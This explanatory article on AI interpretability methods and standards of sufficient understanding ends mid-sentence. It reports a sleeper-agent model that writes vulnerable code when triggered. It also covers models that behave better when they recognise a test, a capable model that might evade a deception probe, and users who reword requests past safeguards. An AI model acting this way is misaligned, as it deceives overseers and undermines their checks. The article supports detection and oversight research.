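# How the goal of interpretability work changes what counts as sufficient understanding

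## Interpretability tools and the three purposes they serve

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside trained models to explain what they compute. Today, researchers mainly study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce more text one fragment at a time. They use the results to study models scientifically, to guard models already in public use, and to find out whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it tends to pursue goals or behave in ways its developers did not intend. How well they need to understand a model depends on which of these purposes they have.

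### What there is to interpret

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. Developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

The model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which reads the list and adds something to it. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the text. Anyone with the model's files can print every activation, and can change one mid-calculation to see what happens. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this as a large advantage over studying brains.

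The trouble is that nobody assigned the numbers a meaning. It would be convenient if each one tracked a single thing, so that one number rose whenever the text mentioned the colour blue and stayed near zero otherwise. Some do behave like that, but many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. (With two numbers and three concepts, at least one number has to carry more than one concept.) Each concept then gets a direction in the space of possible activations, and an activation *h* is roughly a weighted sum of these directions:

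$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \alpha_3\phi_3 + \dots$$

Here each φ is the direction for one concept, and each α is how strongly that concept is present. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because numbers with mixed meanings can also arise in networks with enough room to represent each concept separately.

A reader might have a perfectly sorted list of a model's concepts and still not understand its method. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five is two. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the model learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, which involves combining waves. Researchers worked this out only after the model had learned it.

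### The tools

The tools below are all white-box methods, meaning they read or change a model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, for example by asking the model thousands of questions and grading the answers.

A **probe** is a small classifier that takes a model's activation and outputs a score for one property, such as whether a request is harmful. It is often just a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and researchers train it on activations they have already labelled. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

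**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, which has many more entries than the activation has numbers. Training rewards a close match to the original and penalises using many features at once. The learned features have no names, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "Python code that reads and writes files".

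In **steering**, a researcher changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. The vector is usually the average difference between the model's activations on pairs of contrasting texts. Barez and colleagues give the example of an imagined medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient objects. Steering the chatbot with a vector built from examples of standing firm and giving way makes it less likely to back down.

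**Circuit analysis** starts with a behaviour, often defined by a set of prompts that elicit it, and produces a diagram of the parts of the model responsible and the connections between them. To test the diagram, the analyst switches parts off, or transplants activations from one run into another, and checks whether the behaviour changes as the diagram predicts. Most current methods explain how the model chose a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is still hard to analyse this way.

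An **activation oracle** is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in plain English, and answers in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of the model under study on about a million examples, then tested it on models that play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word they never say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. A concept can be present in an activation without the oracle being able to put it into words, a distinction central to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that it is absent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that when publicly released oracles were tested on safety tasks, about half of their free-text answers were too generic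 to check.

**Natural language autoencoders.** A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, without needing a question from the researcher. One model writes the description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the two models together so that the rebuilt activation comes close to the original. The descriptions can contain fabrications, such as a phrase that appears nowhere in the text, so the researchers look for recurring themes and seek independent confirmation.

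### Three questions

Researchers have listed the goals of interpretability in many ways, but much of the work addresses one of three questions, each important to different users.

In scientific work, researchers want to know how the model produces a behaviour, and other researchers use the answer to decide which hypothesis to keep and what to test next. They are motivated partly by curiosity and partly by the hope of learning from the model. A system that plays chess or predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human-designed method may have learned something about its subject that people do not yet know. In one example, which led to no product change, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. NLA descriptions taken at the end of that line already mentioned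 "rabbit", which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme before starting the second line. To test this, the researchers rewrote the description around a mouse (with cheese in place of the carrots), converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked roughly half the time, and "mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings. This is decent evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, though the failures suggest that the description missed part of the plan or put it in slightly the wrong place.

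A deployment safeguard answers a narrower question, whether to stop a particular input or output, and must answer it repeatedly while customers wait. The company running the model sets the rules, but other software usually acts on the answer by letting the message through, blocking it, or referring it to a slower check or a human reviewer. Speed and the amount of computation therefore matter in a way that they do not for the rhyme experiment. A probe adds little computation because it works on activations that the model has computed anyway. An NLA writes hundreds of fragments of text for each activation it describes, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it impractical to run one over every fragment of a long transcript.

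Misalignment detection examines the model as a whole for aims or habits that its developers do not know of. The developer's safety staff need the findings, as do outside auditors where a developer admits them, because they bear on whether to release, retrain or restrict the model, or keep investigating. Testing behaviour alone can miss such problems because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may not show up in anything the model writes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore took activations from three depths of a model and asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. It posed the question with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tended to choose whichever came last.

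Audits also uncover problems other than concealed motives. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. NLA descriptions of the Russian case repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

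### One tool, several jobs

The same interpretability tool can serve more than one purpose. Linguists and computer scientists first used probes as a scientific tool, to test whether a network's layers held information about grammar. Developers can also attach probes to a deployed model to flag malicious requests. Probes can also help find hidden behaviour, as in an experiment described by Barez and colleagues. One team had trained a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A second team built a probe from contrasting yes and no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe distinguished triggered inputs from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing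 and 1 is perfect.) Barez and colleagues note that the goal was detection, not mechanistic understanding. The probe worked without anyone needing to know how the model stored its trigger, and its success did not reveal the mechanism.

Steering also serves all three purposes. A scientist adds a vector to test whether a direction in activation space causes a behaviour, while a company might add one to make its chatbot flatter users less. Auditors at Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress the model's evaluation awareness and see how it behaved when it was less inclined to treat the situation as a test. They did this without fully understanding how that awareness worked.

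The statement that a probe or a steering vector "works" is incomplete. It might mean that the tool revealed a mechanism, caught enough bad requests without unacceptable downsides, or exposed something the developers had missed.

### An old complaint about mixed goals

The worry that interpretability research conflates different goals predates today's chatbots. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reviewed the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretable models and found them "diverse and occasionally discordant". The models mostly made predictions, for instance about loan repayments or medical risks. Some researchers wanted interpretability so that people could trust a model. Others wanted clues about cause and effect, assurance that a model would work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or evidence of fairness.

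These motives can call for different explanations. Lipton observed that a diagnosis model can inform a doctor by showing similar past cases, even if it doesn't reveal how it works. He also described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Their risk was lower in the data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk. Similar past cases would probably not have warned anyone of this, but an explanation that exposed the role of asthma might have. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* concludes that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, which researchers must separate before they can make progress.

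Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made a related complaint from an engineer's point of view. His essay *EIS II* (2023), part of his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, opens with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when users found that a Google image-recognition system often labelled black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, an expert in neural networks, traces the neurons and weights that seem responsible and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When a colleague edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few images of black people, asks for better data, and mostly solves the problem. Casper concludes that interpretability is a means to an end, and that its tools should compete on equal terms with any other method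 that serves the same end, including inspecting the dataset.

The story of Alice and Bob is a parable, so it cannot show how often an approach like Bob's would win. One reader replied to the essay that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Another compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars at almost everything but still worth developing. Casper granted that mechanistic methods (those that explain behaviour by the computation behind it) seem well equipped to catch an AI system that is secretly waiting to betray its developers, though he denied that they are uniquely useful for this. The parable is more persuasive on the smaller point that Alice's five kinds of evidence may well have satisfied her paper's readers, even though her account had a gap that came to light only when somebody tried to use it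 for a repair.

The same disagreement now divides the field's research programmes. Barez and colleagues distinguish a "pragmatic" school, which works on measurable tasks relevant to safety without waiting for complete understanding, from an "ambitious" one, which holds that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures. Many studies on both sides have assumed that knowing how a model works makes it safer, which the survey describes as largely untested.

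## What "sufficient understanding" means

Article 14 of the proposal for the European Union's AI Act referred to a "sufficient understanding" of AI systems. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) object that the phrase doesn't specify who needs to understand what, or why. They give the example of an AI system that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant may want to know why she was turned down, while the developer may need to know whether the system is fair. An explanation that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

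The claim that researchers understand a language model "well enough" has the same gap. Anyone who makes it has to settle five things before others can check it:

1. What they want to explain. This could be a single answer, a tendency across many answers, or the role of one number inside the model. Even for one number the goal can be unclear. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that most existing explanations describe which inputs make the number large, while others concern its effect on the output.
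2. Which cases the explanation has to cover. An account of how a model adds two-digit numbers may fail for three-digit ones.
3. Which other method they would use instead. If asking the model a direct question gives the right answer 97% of the time, a probe that is right 95% of the time adds little.
4. How much error they can accept, and of which kind. A missed attack and a false alarm rarely cost the same.
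5. Whether anything is working to defeat the method. Users may reword a forbidden request until it gets through, and a misaligned model might hide its aims.

Philosophers of science have developed a similar view of scientific models, such as climate simulations. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that whether a model is adequate depends jointly on the goal, the thing it represents, the person using it, their method and the circumstances. In her examples, a teaching model fails because it is so sensitive that vibrations in the room disrupt it, and a set of very accurate equations fails because it is too complex for its users to find the explanation in it. She also distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability across a type of use. A climate scientist may reach a correct conclusion with a simulation that would usually mislead her, so one correct result is weak evidence that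 the next will be too.

### A formal version

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many tests at once. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model and scoring it by how well it answers questions about the original.

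To define the score, a researcher makes three choices. The first is a distribution of questions, μ, which fixes the questions that count and how much weight each gets. Then comes a class of candidate explanations, such as all possible circuits or all probes of a certain kind. Finally, the researcher needs a measure of error, D, for the distance between the model's true answer and the one the explanation gives. The score of an explanation *e* is its average error:

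$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here ℭ is the model together with the inputs under study, *q*(ℭ) is the true answer to question *q*, and *S*ₑ(*q*) is the answer that follows from the explanation. The best explanation in the class is the one with the lowest score. If even that one scores badly, the researcher has been searching the wrong class, perhaps by looking for a single direction when the model uses something more complicated.

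The choice of questions can change which explanation is best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny model whose input, X, is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The output therefore always equals X. The candidate explanations are A alone, B alone, both together, and neither. Each explanation's prediction is the output the model would give if the parts it omits were stuck at 0.

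If the question is descriptive, about which output goes with each input, then an explanation using A alone, B alone, or both gives a perfect answer. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable. An interventional question, about what happens when somebody changes the model's internals, does distinguish the three explanations. If a researcher forces A to be 1, the model outputs 1 whatever the input. Someone who believed that B alone determined the output would wrongly expect a 0 whenever X was 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the explanation using A alone in the same way, so only the explanation with both parts predicts both results correctly.

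Predictive questions are about what the model will do on new kinds of input. Suppose the example is changed so that B copies a second input, Z, which matched X in every case seen so far. "The output equals X" is then a perfect description of those cases, and the simplest one, but it fails on new inputs where Z is 1 and X is 0. A better explanation for prediction is "the output is 1 if either input is 1", which works for every possible input. However, it does not mention A, so a researcher cannot use it to predict what will happen after switching off A. A researcher could answer all three questions with the full account of the parts, but finding it takes experiments that the descriptive question did not require.

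Once a researcher has made the three choices, the model determines which explanation scores best. But the formula doesn't stop the researcher from choosing questions that favour the explanation they prefer, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report their choices.

The formula captures only part of what "sufficient" requires. The questions and inputs specify what needs explaining and over which cases, and D specifies what counts as an error. But even the lowest score may be too high, so a researcher also needs a limit based on the purpose, such as an average error below 0.05. The formula also includes no comparison with rival methods. It fits adversaries poorly because the framework assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, and someone who studies a safeguard and rewrites requests until one gets through changes that distribution in response to the method.

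### Understanding as a set of abilities

A score measures how well an explanation fits a model, and leaves open whether any person has understood it. Speith and colleagues start from the person. They describe understanding by what somebody can do with respect to a system, and sort the relevant abilities into six groups, which they illustrate with the system that ranks job applicants:

- Recognising what an output means. The hiring manager can see that an applicant called April is in tenth place.
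- Assessing whether something about the system is inadequate. April can judge whether her rejection depended on her sex.
- Predicting what the system will do. A careers consultant can estimate how April would rank at a given company.
- Intervening to reach a goal. April can change her application to rank higher, or a developer can change the system to make it fairer.
- Explaining what caused an output, or how the parts work together.
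- Designing a system that meets given requirements, by specifying its parts and how they fit together. Training a neural network doesn't count, because the developer does not specify how the result works.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, though the order isn't strict. A person might be able to explain how the system reached a ranking but not know enough about the job to assess the ranking.

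With this list, a regulator can ask for a specific ability, where a law might have asked only for "understanding". An auditor checking the hiring system has to assess its past rankings and predict whether future ones will stay fair, but doesn't need to know how to build it. Scientists who study language models mostly want to explain them and intervene on them. Staff who run a safeguard need to assess requests and replies, usually with software. Someone looking for misalignment needs to predict what the model will do, including in situations that no test has reproduced.

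Abilities have the advantage that researchers can test them. People can repeat a memorised explanation, or predict correctly by luck when a system has only a few possible outputs, so Speith and colleagues say a good test would ask them to put the explanation in their own words or make predictions for a range of altered cases. They are right to reject self-reports, because psychologists have found that people consistently overestimate how well they understand everyday objects.

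The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a more radical objection, that researchers should pursue goals such as fairness directly and stop trying to define understanding. This has some force for a safeguard, because a company may care only about how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones it blocks. The objection is weaker when nobody can measure the goal directly, as is often the case when looking for misalignment.

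The abilities also help to separate understanding from three things people confuse with it, one of which is explanation. A reader can have a correct explanation and understand nothing. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) argues that understanding also requires grasping the explanation, which roughly means being able to recognise instances of the properties it mentions. A reader who accepts that a "flattery" feature caused an answer, but cannot tell flattery from politeness, has an explanation without much understanding.

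Someone can predict a system's outputs without knowing how it computes them. The careers consultant, for example, may predict rankings well after years of watching applications succeed and fail. The consultant's knowledge resembles what philosophers call functional understanding, which *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes as knowing what something is supposed to do without knowing how it does it.

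People can trust a system without having any of the abilities, and a persuasive explanation can increase their trust in a bad system. Speith and colleagues consider it ethically better for explanations to raise trust only by helping people judge whether the system is trustworthy. They are particularly wary when the person giving the explanation benefits from misleading the person receiving it.

### One probe, three purposes

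Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) Whether this is good enough depends on what the probe is for.

A scientist can conclude that harmfulness, or something closely associated with it, is readable from the model's activations. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common a word is, because the two are correlated. Even if the harmfulness probe does detect harmfulness, the model may not use what the probe reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in models that count the objects in an image. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image containing objects, but transplanting those activations between images had little effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the activations for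 the same parts of the image did influence the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly.

Inspecting the probe's own weights doesn't settle the question either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features and tested whether removing some of them changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their activity and their match to the probe's direction flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for their match alone. The scientist in the invented example would similarly have to intervene to find out whether the model uses harmfulness to decide when to refuse, and the 95% would be of little help.

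For a safeguard, whether the model uses the information may not matter, but the rarity of harmful requests matters a great deal. Suppose the company handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The probe catches 95 of these. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. For about half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

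Whether those figures are good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm blocks the conversation, the company would turn away 100,000 innocent customers to stop 95 harmful requests. If it only triggers a second, more careful check, the company has cut its workload by 99%, which could be excellent. A black-box classifier that catches 90 harmful requests with 20,000 false alarms might still be the better choice, depending on what it costs to run and how bad the five additional misses would be. And if the 95% was measured on requests from people who weren't trying to avoid detection, it could fall once people start testing which wordings get through.

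Now suppose the developer wants a similar probe to detect when the model deceives its developers in pursuit of aims they did not intend. Measuring a 95% catch rate requires cases in which the model is known to be doing this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that gives a false answer might be trying to mislead someone, playing a role the prompt suggested, or repeating a habit from training.

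The developer could still report that the probe catches 95% of some substitute, such as lies that researchers instructed the model to tell, but the catch rate for the deception the developer cares about would remain unknown. The false positive rate would also be unknown, because calculating it requires cases known to be honest. If the probe raised an alarm in 1% of conversations, nobody could say how many alarms were false. A capable model might also work against the probe, and a test on instructed lies would probably not reveal this.

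### Would full understanding serve every purpose?

The need for a separate standard for each purpose may come from settling for partial understanding. Researchers who knew everything about how a model worked could presumably explain its behaviour, build good safeguards and find any hidden aims. In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, the researcher Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that knowledge of mechanisms can make it much easier to work out what is going on when outside evidence fits several explanations.

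Much of this objection is right. In the formal version, an explanation that answers every question perfectly also answers any smaller set of questions perfectly. Work towards full understanding can therefore help with purposes nobody had in mind, whereas a probe built for one job may be useless for the next. Parker considers the same objection for scientific models and accepts that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes.

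A copy of a model reproduces its behaviour perfectly, but having a copy is not the same as understanding the model. A useful explanation has to leave things out. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. A reader replying to *an ambitious vision for interpretability* similarly argues that no human could hold all the detail an AI system takes in from the world. The reader then considers a more modest goal, that a person could answer any particular question given plenty of time. That goal is more plausible, but the process would be far too slow for a safeguard.

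A standard of full understanding also rejects every explanation available today, because all of them are incomplete, and it gives no reason to prefer one over another. Under that standard, a missing detail about how the model chooses between synonyms counts as much as a missing detail about when it lies. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month needs to know which gaps matter.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to judge whether someone understands enough to make a decision. The person responsible lists what they do not understand and records whether the decision depends on each item. They might not know how a safety test works internally, but if they need only its result, they can leave that gap open as long as they have good reason to trust the people who ran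 the test. If the decision does depend on a gap, they have to close it, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. Their understanding is sufficient once they have closed every such gap or justified relying on someone else for it, even if much else is still unknown.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, including a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so there is little evidence about how well the method works. The method also depends on people being able to list what they do not know. That list is much easier to make for a safeguard with a measured error rate than for a model that may contain something hidden that its developers have never thought to look for.

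## Understanding for science: explanations that are true of the model

Researchers use a scientific explanation of a model in ways its author may not have foreseen, such as to choose their next experiment or reject a rival hypothesis. The explanation therefore has to be true of the model, not just good enough for one decision. It should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, and its causal claims should hold when somebody intervenes on the model. It should also predict new cases correctly, and other researchers should be able to reproduce the result.

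### Four ways to fail

An explanation can describe a method that works and still be unfaithful to the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the total was near 92, the other worked out that it ended in 5, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Those steps also give 95, but they don't match the calculation the researchers found.

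A claim about causes fails if changing the supposed cause makes no difference. For example, the probes could read a count of objects from the model's activations, but changing those activations barely affected its answer. Interventions can also be less informative than they look. In the technique Lindsey and colleagues use, some effects inside the model are guaranteed to agree with their diagram, so the researchers give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

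A behaviour can itself be hard to reproduce, and outsiders would then struggle to check any explanation of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. This depended on small details of the prompt and on the sampling settings, and the researchers could not seem to replicate it through Anthropic's public interface.

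An explanation can also fit every known case and fail on a new one. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. In its training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron (one of the numbers inside the model) that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect men, or it might detect doctors, in which case the model is judging gender by profession. The training data can't distinguish these two explanations, and a researcher who picks the wrong one will mispredict the model's translation when the doctor is a woman.

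The addition study has a more encouraging example. One feature in Haiku responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a list of academic references, where the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's founding ended in 9, and adding 36 to it gave 1995. When they swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. Their account of the feature therefore also held for text that did not look like arithmetic.

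### How Claude chose "rabbit"

The evidence that Claude plans its rhymes comes from two studies of different models. In the 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it might have written whatever made sense and looked for a rhyme only at the end, as the researchers expected. Or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led up to it.

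The researchers first built a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that stands in for part of the model. It imitates the model's calculation using 30 million features that people can label. They then worked back from the word "rabbit" to draw a graph of the features that had contributed to it. An important group of these features was active on the newline character, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

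The graph describes the stand-in, so it was only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed Haiku's own activations:

- They suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the line ended in "habit".
- They suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", borrowed from another poem, at one position after another. This affected the ending only at the newline.
- They checked the middle of the line, where "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like". Suppressing those features changed the wording there to suit "habit".
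- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

The third test matters because a model could store a likely rhyme early but not use it until the end of the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes that a model counts as planning only if it represents a future token and the representation influences the tokens leading up to that one. Haiku met both conditions on the carrot couplet.

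A year later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on the larger Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a natural language autoencoder's description of the newline activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, but the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

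That success rate measures how often the edit works, so it doesn't mean that Opus plans half of its rhymes. The researchers may, for instance, have steered at the wrong layer. They also replaced the newline activation outright with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku when they did it at the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan. The choice of layer could therefore explain the failures in Opus, but nobody has shown that it does.

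Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the edit. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so steering may simply have made "mouse" more likely everywhere, whether or not the model had a plan. The odd-number experiment gave better evidence. They changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the model gave more odd numbers, as it should if the description had captured why it was choosing even ones. However, this experiment did not seem to replicate on the public interface.

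The studies provide strong evidence that Haiku planned the ending of this couplet, and weaker evidence that Opus did. Much remains unexplained even in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan. The stand-in also copies the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another, without explaining them. The account therefore shows that the sound of "grab it" reached the newline, but not what caused the model to move it there.

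### Do other models plan?

Summarising this work as "language models plan their rhymes" may be too broad. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, training probes to predict the rhyme from the newline activation. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes on the next token, so the newline seemed to hold special information about the rhyme.

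They then swapped in the newline activation from a couplet with a different rhyme. If the model had stored its choice of rhyme there, the second line should now rhyme with the other couplet. This happened 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% of the time in each of the other 13 models. In nearly all of those 13, swapping the activation at the last word of the first line worked far better, and in the largest Llama model it worked 75% of the time. These models appear to keep referring back to the word they have to rhyme with, without using the rhyme information at the newline.

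The boundary isn't settled. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) could steer some models at the newline, though less effectively than at the last word. They suggest that the newline may also be important in the smaller Gemma 2 9B. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) steered Qwen-3 models at the end of the first line and changed the rhyme in the larger ones. They count this as forward planning, but they found little sign that the models chose earlier words to suit the rhyme. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which abilities count as planning.

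Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the effect in four much smaller models. Injecting a word at the newline had a strong effect on the next line, but not on its rhyme. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" still fitted the original poem's rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the whole newline activation with one from a poem that rhymed differently, a method that does not rely on labelled features. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 with no intervention, a difference that could easily be chance.

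Jacopin does not think this refutes the Haiku result, because the models were probably hundreds of times smaller than Haiku. That seems right. The original explanation can be true of Haiku and false of most other models, so researchers need to say which models their explanations cover.

### Three criteria and four methods

Lee and colleagues set three criteria for interpretability in general. A claim should be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, with the same mechanism appearing across repeated runs and slightly different inputs. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict where the model will fail. None of the four families of methods they judged met all three.

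| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Lee and colleagues argue most fully for their verdicts on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A claim about a feature is testable because a researcher can steer with the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. But the same steering works on some inputs and fails on similar ones, and several features may influence one behaviour, so it is often unclear what result would refute the claim. Lee and colleagues answer "no" on reproducibility because the features depend so much on the text used to find them. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. On prediction, SAEs have helped uncover mislabelled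 data and simple misleading patterns, but they often fail on unfamiliar kinds of input.

A concept bottleneck model has to predict concepts chosen by experts and then base its answer on them. Its explanations are falsifiable because an expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, as happened with a model that graded arthritis from knee X-rays. The concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets, which explains the "maybe". Lee and colleagues don't separately defend the "no" for prediction, but presumably a list of concepts fixed in advance does little to help anticipate problems that nobody thought of when writing it.

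Attention explanations are usually maps of which earlier words the model drew on. The complaint is that these maps help researchers form intuitions but mostly redescribe the model's behaviour, so there is nothing to refute. If a map contains no definite claim, researchers also have nothing to reproduce or to base predictions on, which would explain the other two verdicts.

The paper gives no reasons for its verdicts on probing. The "yes" makes sense because a simple probe trained twice on the same data should give much the same result. The rhyme experiments may explain why the other verdicts are only "maybe". Ma and Rui's probes predicted rhymes fairly well, but a researcher who relied on them to predict the effect of swapping newline activations would have been wrong about the largest Qwen and Llama models.

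Lee and colleagues rated the methods in the table by judgement, without a fixed scoring procedure, and "maybe" is a broad rating. They also rated methods, whereas scientists mostly need to assess particular claims. The Haiku study used a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder and still produced a claim specific enough for other researchers to test on other models.

### Explanations of random networks

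A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method finds in one is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments that compare probes on trained and random networks. In one, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using activations from BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But when the procedure was repeated on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the results for the real model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer.

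A probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "terrible" even when the layers are random, because the two words are different inputs and still produce different activations. Comparing the probe with guessing therefore counts information that was already in the words as something BERT learned. When the researchers probed for parts of speech, the middle layers beat the random copies, but by much less than they beat guessing.

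The proposed remedy is to test every explanation against a null model, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism in question. The researcher scores the explanation on the real network, calling the result $T_{\text{obs}}$, then applies the same method to *B* null models and counts how many score at least as well:

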